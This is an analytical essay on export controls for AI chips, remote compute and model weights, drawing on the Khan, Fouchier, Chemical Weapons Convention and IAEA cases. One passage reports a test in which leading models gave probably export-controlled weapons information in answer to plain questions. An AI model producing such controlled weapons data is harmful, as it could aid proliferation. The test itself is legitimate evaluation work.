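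"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about ten years to reach California's level of 10^26. The threshold therefore covers the clusters that train leading models but not ordinary business customers.

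An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its chips between connected buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "linked data centers" count together if they share resources and work as one. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. It would have trouble training one large model across them, but it could run many copies of an already trained model.

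The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media app shows each person. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is sensible in principle, but it makes the control depend again on how the chips are used. A customer could use the same chips to rank videos by day and train a language model at night, and the data centre would have to monitor the customer's work to know.

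The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The destination triggers this requirement regardless of what the exporter knows, so it applies to an honest university as well as to a front company. Companies based in the United States or with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

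### Failure or supplement?

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says the rule closes a gap by bringing protection against remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. It reasons that companies that cannot import chips should not be able to get the same computing power over the internet. Officials also argue that this computing power could help develop weapons and support cyber-espionage.

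The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre arrangements "contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions when it rented chips to a Chinese customer had good reason to think it was acting lawfully.

The process has drawn complaints too. BIS did not take public comments before the rule took effect, although it is accepting them until January 2027. It has also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen this happen with a BIS rule. That doesn't make the rule wrong, but BIS's staff will have to run a system that others designed.

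Another objection to the exemption for American companies is that a Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a licence while a nearby American competitor does not, even if both have the same customers. The government could answer that it can more easily inspect and punish a company with an American parent. That is a fair reason, though the exemption also helps American business.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register requires the buyer to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A Chinese company may therefore be able to buy some advanced chips at home with a licence, while a data centre abroad needs a licence to rent it large amounts of computing power.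 The two policies are consistent only if officials judge both kinds of application by the same standard.

Purpose-based control did fail in one respect. Suppliers could not say whether a future model would serve weapons or military intelligence, so BIS asked them about customers and quantities instead. It had done something similar for chip factories in January 2025. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes "bright-line rules" to help factories recognise risky orders. Under these rules, a factory must presume that certain advanced chips are for AI data centres unless it can show otherwise.

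The licences for the five countries are better seen as a supplement. Before the chips leave, they let officials check an order against intelligence the exporter does not have. BIS's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which also covered some model weights, would have required licences worldwide, but BIS dropped that plan after industry and allies protested. Licensing exports to only five countries is much less burdensome, though smugglers can move to a sixth. A front company in Malaysia can also name the same false end user on a licence application as on a certificate, so the licences will help only if officials check applicants' claims.

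## What happens when the export is knowledge?

Export law tries to control instructions as well as equipment, because weapons programmes need both. If exported pumps turn up in a weapons plant, governments can at least cut off the spare parts, and inspectors who get inside can count the pumps. Neither measure helps with a design that an engineer has memorised or a file that somebody has copied.

### Designs, software and conversations

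US export regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. An engineer in Ohio who emails the drawings of a controlled pump to Brazil has exported them. Lawyers call this an intangible transfer. EU law covers it too, even when someone describes the design over the telephone.

In the United States, an export can also happen without anything crossing a border. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company that releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The Bureau's *§ 734.15 Release* counts spoken and written exchanges as releases, along with inspections that reveal the technology. A factory tour can therefore need a licence if a visiting foreign engineer could learn a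 controlled process by looking at the machines. Lawful permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, are exempt, according to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*.

Whether a disclosure counts as a deemed export depends mainly on the recipient's nationality. Employers can check nationality much more easily than intentions, but it is a crude guide to what someone will do. An employer may need a licence to show a drawing to a loyal engineer from a restricted country, but not to show it to a spy with a green card.

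Two exclusions remove a great deal of knowledge from these rules. The first, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, covers unclassified technology and software that anyone can get and pass on freely, whether from a library, an open conference or a public website. Controlling what everybody can already read would achieve little. But some published encryption software stays under the regulations, as do files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun.

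The second exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. A university team can work on a sensitive subject with foreign students because it intends to publish. The exclusion applies even if no journal accepts the paper, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. But if a company decides to keep its results secret, they become subject to the regulations, as the bureau's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* explains. An AI company that never publishes its training methods therefore cannot rely on this exclusion for them.

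### Why promises about knowledge are weak

Suppose the company in Ohio hires a foreign engineer, who promises to use what she learns only for dairy pumps. Three years later she goes home and takes a job at a chemical plant. No inspector can check what she remembers or make her return it. She can also teach colleagues who made no such promise.

She may have meant the promise when she made it. If so, the company would have learned nothing useful by questioning her in the first year, because she had no plan to break it. An end-use condition on a pump has the same weakness, as the bankrupt dairy showed, but a pump wears out and can be in only one factory at a time, while knowledge can be used for permitted and forbidden purposes at the same time.

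American export rules once counted it as a release when someone in another country applied personal knowledge or experience acquired in the United States (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). To enforce this, officials would have had to find out what a former employee was doing at a foreign workplace and where she had learned to do it. The current definition of a release does not list this use of knowledge.

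The law therefore has to act mostly before the first lesson, when the recipient's eventual purpose is hardest to know. Acting too late can have serious consequences, as when A. Q. Khan used what he had learned about centrifuges in the Netherlands to help Pakistan build nuclear weapons.

### A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven, joined the Amsterdam engineering firm FDO in 1972. FDO did contract work for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. Urenco uses centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter atoms that sustain a chain reaction. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if the gas passes through them enough times, material for a bomb.

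FDO soon sent Khan to the enrichment plant at Almelo, although he did not have clearance to visit. In May 1974, India tested its first nuclear device. Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered his help. That autumn, he spent 16 days at Almelo translating secret documents on two German centrifuge designs. Officials became suspicious, and in October 1975 FDO moved him to other work. He left for Pakistan in December, taking the designs and detailed knowledge of which companies made the parts.

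| Step | Control that could have applied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1972: Khan starts work and visits Almelo | Security clearance, limits on access | His employer let him in without the right clearance |
| 1974: he translates the design documents | Need-to-know rules | The project gave him the documents |
| 1975: officials suspect him | Arrest, questioning | His employer moved him to other work |
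| December 1975: he leaves | Export rules and secrecy laws for papers, but nothing for memory | He left freely |
| 1976–79: Pakistan buys parts | Control lists, a catch-all clause | Many parts were unlisted, and European countries had no catch-all clause |
| 1987–2003: his network supplies other states | Export laws where the suppliers worked | The laws were weak or missing, and officials seized one shipment in 2003 |

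The first two controls had the best chance of keeping the designs secret, and neither depended on Khan's purpose. He may well have had no plan to help build a bomb when he took the job, since India had not yet tested one. If he had said in 1972 that he would use his knowledge only for civilian enrichment, he could have been telling the truth.

By 1975 the authorities had reason to doubt Khan's purpose. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in the mid-1970s, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could watch him. If that is right, he went free because officials decided to let him go, not because of a gap in the law. But he had already read the documents, and an arrest could have kept him from using them only while he was in prison. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information and sentenced him to four years.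 An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because prosecutors had not properly served the summons.

An end-use rule could have done more good after A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands. The leak of the centrifuge drawings could not be undone, but Pakistan still had to buy special steel tubes, vacuum valves and inverters, which control the speed of the motors. In 1978 a British subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric sold it inverters after being told they were for a textile mill. Britain then added such inverters to its control list, but the first batch had already arrived, and Pakistan's engineers learned to make their own. With a catch-all clause, British officials could have stopped the first order as soon as they doubted the textile mill story.

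That stopped being true once Pakistan could make the parts. From 1987, Khan's network supplied centrifuge designs or components to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. A factory in Malaysia made parts for the Libyan order, and its owners said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. To prevent these sales, any condition the Dutch had placed on Khan in 1972 would have had to bind Pakistani sellers, a Malaysian factory and buyers who had never dealt with the Netherlands. In October 2003, Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan pardoned him and passed a comprehensive export control law later that year.

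Even then, investigators could not say where all the designs had gone. Swiss authorities found electronic drawings of a nuclear warhead on computers belonging to a family of engineers in the network. The Swiss government destroyed its files on the case, but nobody could be sure those were the only copies.

### The H5N1 paper

Khan took a company's secrets, whereas the dispute over Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, arose because he wanted to publish his own work openly. In 2011, Fouchier's team showed that a modified H5N1 bird flu virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects humans but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier wanted to tell health officials which mutations to look for. Others worried that the paper would also help somebody make the virus.

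An American advisory board first recommended that journals leave out the details of the method, then changed its mind in March 2012. The Dutch government separately required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the final paper to *Science*, a journal based in Washington. He first said he would publish without one, then applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April, and *Science* published the paper in June 2012.

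Erasmus went to court to argue that it had never needed a licence. The government was applying a list control. The EU's list included the virus and the technology for producing it, so the licence requirement depended on the paper's subject, whatever its readers intended. The EU rules exempted information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research", defined as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily aimed at a practical goal.

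In September 2013, a Dutch district court ruled for the government. It held that making the virus spread through the air was a practical goal, so the research exemption did not apply. Erasmus also argued that other scientists had already published the methods. The court answered that the team had combined them in a new way and obtained a new result, which was not in the public domain. It thought the exemptions should be narrow because the rules were meant to prevent the spread of weapons.

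In July 2015, the Amsterdam appeal court set this ruling aside without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence. It reasoned that Erasmus had received the licence it applied for and so no longer had a legal interest in the case. The dispute therefore produced no binding answer on when a paper on a dangerous virus counts as basic research.

The 2013 reasoning on the practical goal is hard to apply, because scientists often have to make something happen to learn how it works. Fouchier made the virus to find out whether it could become a pandemic strain. The American exclusion would probably have been simpler, since it depends on whether researchers intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions. But an exclusion that covers nearly every paper gives the government no chance to stop a very dangerous one.

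An end-use condition would have been useless here. The government could have asked Fouchier what he planned to do with the virus, but no licence could limit what the recipients, the readers of *Science*, did with the research. Officials could approve publication, refuse it or ask for cuts. That choice came late, since editors and reviewers in the United States already had the first version of the manuscript. After publication, governments could still control who had access to virus samples or suitable laboratories.

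### The 2025 control on weights

Model weights are as easy to copy as Fouchier's paper, but using them takes far less skill. Someone with a centrifuge design still has to build the centrifuge, while someone with the weights already has the finished model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also known as the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced the first American control on weights as a list entry, number 4E091. The entry covered the weights of closed models that took 10^26 or more operations to train, the same figure as in the California bill vetoed four months earlier. An exporter would have needed a licence for any destination, whatever the recipient planned to do.

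Suppose a California company had trained such a model in 2025. If a Brazilian bank wanted a copy to run on its own servers, officials would normally have refused. If a Japanese bank wanted one, the company could have used a licence exception for 18 close partners of the United States, as long as the bank took specified security measures. Either bank could have used the model over the internet, because the rule placed no new limits on that kind of access. (Whether remote access is itself an export became a live question in June 2026.)

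The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two reasons for refusing most licences. A terrorist group that obtained the weights might have the model's abilities permanently, so a single diversion could be extremely dangerous. The weights are also easy to copy, so one diversion could lead to many more. Officials considered it more practical to stop the first copy than to judge each recipient's purpose. This approach was clearly better timed than the catch-all clauses. It also relied on something developers know, which is roughly how much computation they used. BIS extended its reach by claiming authority over models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology.

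The control left open the route Khan had used, which was access through a job. The "E" in 4E091 stands for technology, which the deemed-export rule covers, unlike object code, the machine-readable form of software. Giving a foreign engineer in San Francisco access to the weights would therefore normally have required a licence. But BIS exempted everyone employed by a company based in the United States or one of the 18 partners. The exemption was reasonable, because a large part of the AI workforce in America is foreign and the companies could hardly have operated without it. However, the rule then relied on each company's own security to control which employees could reach the files.

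BIS also excluded published weights. A developer could train a published model further without bringing it under the control, as long as the extra training used no more than 2×10^25 operations or 25% of the original training compute, whichever was higher. BIS excluded closed models weaker than the best open one too, since no one would have a reason to steal a model when a better one was free.

Each of these exclusions makes sense alone, but together they produce an odd result. The California company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one bank in Brazil, but not to post them where anyone could download them. Posting them could also have exempted other companies' models from the control, by raising the level of the best open model. In January 2025, BIS defended the exclusion for open weights on the grounds that it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations,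 and that their benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks "for now".

Those facts changed quickly. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put the model within one generation of the best American models. If 4E091 had still been in force, the release might have removed all but the newest American models from its scope.

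No exporter ever had to follow the control. Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, BIS announced that it had begun to rescind the whole rule (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). GAO later concluded that this announcement was not a final action, and the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, unenforced, until the interim final rule of 19 November 2026 formally rescinded it. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the parts that the new rule removes. Closed weights are therefore no longer on the control list, and the government has to rely on catch-all clauses and is-informed letters to control them.

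### Where controls can act on open weights

The catch-all clauses do not cover published weights, because they apply only to items subject to the export regulations, and published software and technology are not. A developer that posts its weights on a public website normally needs no licence, even if it suspects that a weapons laboratory will download them.

BIS could change this with a new exception to the published-information exclusion, like the ones for encryption and gun files. The gun exception is the closer precedent, because it covers files that a machine can use directly, as model weights are, but not ordinary writing about guns. But such an exception would bind American developers much more effectively than Chinese ones. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026, and that the next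 day the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and run it.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The Khan case supports the general idea, because even after the centrifuge designs had leaked, governments could still have blocked shipments of the inverters that a working centrifuge also needed.

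For open weights, the most obvious equivalent of the inverters is computing power. Chip export controls can slow a company that wants to train a downloaded model much further or run millions of copies. They are much less useful against someone who wants only one copy, since a few servers can run even a large open model. The November 2026 rule on remote access starts at about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than that person would need. Existing limits on what Americans may do for a foreign weapons programme would also cover helping to adapt a model.

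A government could prevent a dangerous ability from spreading only by acting before the model is published. A rule at that stage would have to depend on what the model can do, since a model that nobody has downloaded has no end user. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, now that developers on every continent share and adapt open models. That may be right about leadership, but the extra time can still improve safety if hospitals and power companies use it to repair their software.

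### Are weights speech?

Requiring a licence before publication would raise a constitutional problem in the United States. The First Amendment protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that make people get permission before they speak.

The leading precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Encryption was then subject to export controls, and the State Department refused him permission to publish the source code or a paper describing it. Lawfare recounts how Bernstein sued and won in a district court, which held that the source code, like the paper, was speech. A panel of the appeal court agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing, so Bernstein's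 victory is a weaker precedent than people sometimes suggest.

Programmers can read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights therefore generally express nothing, and that a limit on sending them targets what they do. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even on source code. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did.

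Another Lawfare essay is more cautious. It separates an AI system into its inputs, outputs, algorithm and weights, and warns that lawmakers could lose in court if they are careless about which of these they regulate. A ban on publishing a model's weights because of the political opinions in its outputs would be very hard to defend. The argument about function is stronger for a rule on models that can help make nerve gas.

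Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests that Congress or an agency should build First Amendment protections into any licensing system from the start, since it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems wise, because a court could otherwise strike the system down years later, after companies and foreign governments had adjusted to it.

The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that censored films. It required a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and a censor who carries the burden of proof. American export licensing works differently. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most licensing decisions from the usual law on court review of agencies, and the presumption of denial in 4E091 placed the burden on the applicant. This mattered little for a control on closed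 weights, whose owners did not want to publish them, but it would matter a great deal if BIS extended the control to open models.

A scientific paper that explains how to train a dangerous model is plainly speech, whatever courts decide about model weights. An American researcher in Fouchier's position would have a much stronger free-speech case than a company that wants to publish weights.

### When the model writes the controlled document

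A user can also get controlled knowledge from a model without having its weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers this. The State Department's arms export rules, known as ITAR, control information needed to design or produce a weapon, such as a missile guidance design, whether an engineer or a chatbot wrote it.

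The Law Reform Institute tested whether this could happen. With an expert who had worked on such classifications for the State Department, it asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several kinds of weapon. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers did not try to bypass the models' safeguards, so a determined user could probably get more. But they did not build anything to check the answers, and a wrong design for a missile part is much less dangerous than a correct one.

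According to Just Security, the company that runs the model is probably the exporter, because it decides who has access and what safeguards to use. Civil penalties for export violations do not depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model. This is much stricter than the catch-all clauses, under which the company in Ohio is safe if it honestly saw no red flags.

Many of the model's answers are published information, and the company could argue that they all are because the model learned from public websites. But a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that no source contains, much as the Dutch court thought Fouchier had done with known methods. Giving an answer privately to one person is also different from publishing it.

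The company would find this rule very hard to follow. An expert may need hours to decide whether a document is controlled, and the answer depends on the recipient. Information that may lawfully go to a Canadian in Canada without a licence may be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. A model answers in seconds, often without access to the user's true location. The company could avoid the legal risk by blocking every question near a controlled subject, but that would also shut out students of aerospace and chip design, who could turn to Chinese models.

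Just Security therefore recommends strict rules for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones elsewhere, with an allowance for what foreign models can already do. This is a sensible compromise, since developers can test a model much more thoroughly for a short list of dangerous subjects than for everything on the control lists. It also moves towards a capability trigger, because developers would have to find out beforehand what their models could teach.

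An AI company can make a deemed export before it releases a model, if the model has few safeguards and gives a foreign employee a controlled design. For such cases, Just Security proposes a technology control plan, which universities and defence companies already use. The company would screen staff, log what they ask the model and restrict who can use it, much as FDO could have restricted who saw the centrifuge drawings in 1974.

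## Have rules about purpose ever worked?

End-use conditions did little to keep chips or centrifuge designs where governments wanted them, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the most successful arms control treaties, also relies on rules about purpose. It took effect in 1997, and nearly every country has joined it. Nuclear trade began with a weaker rule, a promise about purpose that nobody had the right to check.

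### The general purpose criterion

A treaty that banned a list of poisons would miss new ones and ban some that people need. Chlorine killed soldiers in the First World War, and water companies use it to make tap water safe. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore makes purpose the test. Under the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a toxic chemical is a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the types and quantities must fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

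OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention lists permitted purposes, not forbidden ones, and that a chemical that fits none of them is a weapon. The permitted purposes are peaceful work (such as industry, farming, research and medicine), protection against poisons, law enforcement, and military uses that don't depend on poisoning anyone. By contrast, a catch-all clause in export controls allows unlisted goods to be exported unless the exporter knows of, or is told of, a forbidden use.

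The words about types and quantities let an inspector test a stated purpose without having to know anyone's intentions. A cancer laboratory can plausibly keep a few milligrams of ricin, a poison from castor beans, but it could not justify fifty kilograms as research.

The criterion also covers poisons that the treaty does not list. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Members did not add Novichoks to the treaty's lists until the next year, but the attack still broke the treaty. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists had once studied as a painkiller. The head of the OPCW replied in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical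 used to kill counts as a chemical weapon, whatever its origin. The definition therefore covered epibatidine, though it did not protect Navalny.

Sometimes the purpose is clear from the setting. Chayes, Meselson and Smith, in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, argue that the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion applies to tear gas, so police may use it on a riot but an army may not use it in battle. OPCW teams have confirmed tear gas in several samples from the battlefield in Ukraine, where riot control could not have been the purpose. The OPCW has no mandate there to determine who used it.

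### Schedules, declarations and inspections

The Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine which chemicals governments must declare and which sites inspectors visit, but they do not define what the treaty bans. Schedule 1 contains the chemicals with little or no permitted use, according to a World Trade Organization trade guide. The treaty strictly limits their transfer, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total.

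| Type of site | Example of what it handles | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin or ricin, in small amounts for research or protection | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient from which armies made mustard gas | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a First World War poison that plastics factories need in bulk | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | 130 |

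The plants in the last row make nothing on the schedules, but some have equipment that could quite easily switch to making a weapon. They received most of the year's 200 inspections, which took place in 39 countries.

An inspection starts from what the government has declared. The American Chemical Society describes routine inspections as cooperative visits in which inspectors check the contents of declarations. It counted more than 5,000 declared industrial sites by 2014. If that number is still about the same, 200 visits a year would average one visit per site every 25 years, although inspectors go to the riskiest sites more often. The OPCW used to carry out 241 industry inspections a year. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but in March the Director-General warned that travel costs and poor security might make the 2026 plan impossible.

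India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention reports that eight countries destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of the chemical agents they had declared. This is a huge achievement for the treaty, but it is little evidence of whether the general purpose criterion works, because the countries had already admitted that the chemicals were weapons. The criterion matters most in civilian industry, where success is much harder to measure because it means that no factory has secretly switched to making weapons.

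To deal with hidden sites, the Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection in another member's territory at short notice. No member did so in the Convention's first 25 years, probably because an accuser would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing and could expect a demand in return. The OPCW's staff have no authority to act on their own initiative, as the Director-General told members when faced with allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war.

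### What Syria hid

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after sarin rockets killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared a stockpile and 27 production facilities. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), other countries helped destroy the chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 facilities.

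The declaration was false, and Bashar al-Assad's government went on using chemical weapons while Syria was a member of the treaty. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe, for example, that an air force helicopter dropped a pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. Inspectors had raised 26 problems with the declaration and settled only seven by May 2026. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this did not produce a truthful declaration.

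Inspectors made progress after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government let them in. They now suspect more than 100 sites beyond the 26 that Syria declared. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Russia's delegate to the Security Council questioned how quickly the OPCW had assigned blame. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, reports that Syria amended its declaration on 15 June. By September, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

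Access did not guarantee that inspectors could examine what they were told about. In August 2025, former weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The inspectors asked the authorities to keep the cylinders in place, but security problems delayed the visit until January 2026, and by then they were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and destroyed at a local scrapyard, where the inspectors found parts that might have come from them.

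The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon was clear enough to judge Syria, since a rocket full of sarin has no permitted purpose. The treaty failed there because inspectors depended on a dishonest government to tell them where to look. Even so, they knew from early on that Syria's declaration was inconsistent, and they would have known less without the right to check it.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what happens without that right. It took effect in 1975 with a very similar test of purposes, types and quantities, but no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Other countries strongly suspected the truth but could not confirm it until Russia's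 president admitted it in 1992.

### The reactor that Canada gave India

In 1956, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS. India promised to use the reactor and everything it produced only for peaceful purposes. The United States sold India the heavy water it needed for the reactor on a similar promise. Neither agreement gave international inspectors the right to track the plutonium that forms in a reactor's fuel, because the international inspection system hardly existed yet.

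CIRUS started up in 1960, and by the mid-1960s India could extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. In 1971, Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would reconsider its help if India used Canadian equipment to make a nuclear explosive. Gandhi declined to discuss a hypothetical case. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device containing about six kilograms of CIRUS plutonium under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

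That description sounds absurd now, but it was harder to dismiss then. The United States had exploded nuclear devices to dig craters and release natural gas, and the Soviet Union was still doing so. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also provided for sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions. India had not signed that treaty, and its agreement with Canada did not define "peaceful". The same device could move a hill or destroy a city, so India's promise of peaceful use gave no way to tell a permitted explosion from a forbidden one. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said the device had been a bomb.

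Canada cut off its nuclear help within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended it for good in 1976. India kept the reactor, the plutonium and the knowledge, and ran CIRUS until 2010. Canada fared worse than an exporter whose pumps are diverted, because it knew exactly where its reactor was and still could not enforce the peaceful-use condition.

The main supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, published in 1978, required recipients to promise not to use supplied items for any nuclear explosive, even one they called peaceful. The guidelines also required international inspection of the items on an agreed list, known as the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers inspections. The group now relied on checking where the material was instead of arguing about what counted as peaceful.

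This still left a loophole. A country could accept inspectors at a foreign-built reactor and make bombs with a reactor of its own. In 1992, after inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued a bomb at undeclared sites, the group agreed to supply only countries that accepted full-scope safeguards, which means inspection of all their nuclear material, wherever it came from. The rule was sound, but in 2008 the suppliers, led by the United States, exempted India because they wanted the trade and the alliance more.

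### Counting plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that carries out nuclear inspections, works out the technical routes by which a country could get material for a bomb. The IAEA defines this analysis as one that "does not involve judgements about a State's intention". The agency then tries to detect the loss of a certain amount of material within a certain time.

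The amount is the "significant quantity", roughly how much material it takes before the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, which allows for losses in manufacturing. The time depends on how long it would take to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming the factories are ready.

| Diverted material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb parts |
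|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Timely detection means noticing that nuclear material is missing before it is made into a bomb, so that other governments can respond. Inspectors seal containers, film storage rooms and check accounting records, and they can do all this without knowing what the owner intends. If a store began the year with 100 kilograms, received 40 and shipped 30, it should hold 110, and any shortfall needs an explanation.

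The targets are compromises, however. The IAEA's advisers proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The traditional goal for separated plutonium is to detect a loss within a month, but converting plutonium metal for use in a weapon takes only 7 to 10 days. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses a threshold of 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, at member states' expense. Moore sees an arguable "hole" if a country can divert enough for a weapon while staying under the agency's threshold.

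Measurement error adds to the problem in large plants. A factory that extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also have to rely on cameras and seals.

Inspectors also struggle to prove that nothing is hidden. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries, 137 of which had accepted both full inspections and an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency could conclude that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material.

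### Would the same conditions hold for model weights?

Rules about purpose have worked best when inspectors had something to count, the right to look for it, and time to act before it did harm. Canada had none of these protections in India. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors all three at declared sites, but much less at hidden ones.

Model weights are hard to count in any useful way. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves the store 8 kilograms short, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an audit finds nothing missing. Quantity also doesn't reveal purpose. The cancer laboratory's fifty kilograms of ricin would show that it wasn't just doing research, but a hospital and a criminal gang each need only one copy of a model, and the copies are identical.

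Computing power is easier to count, because chips are physical and leading models need thousands of them. But a computing threshold is a weaker measure than a significant quantity, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computation. Better bomb designs also reduce the plutonium a weapon needs, which is one reason people dispute the significant quantity of 8 kilograms, but experts disagree about that figure by a factor of about two.

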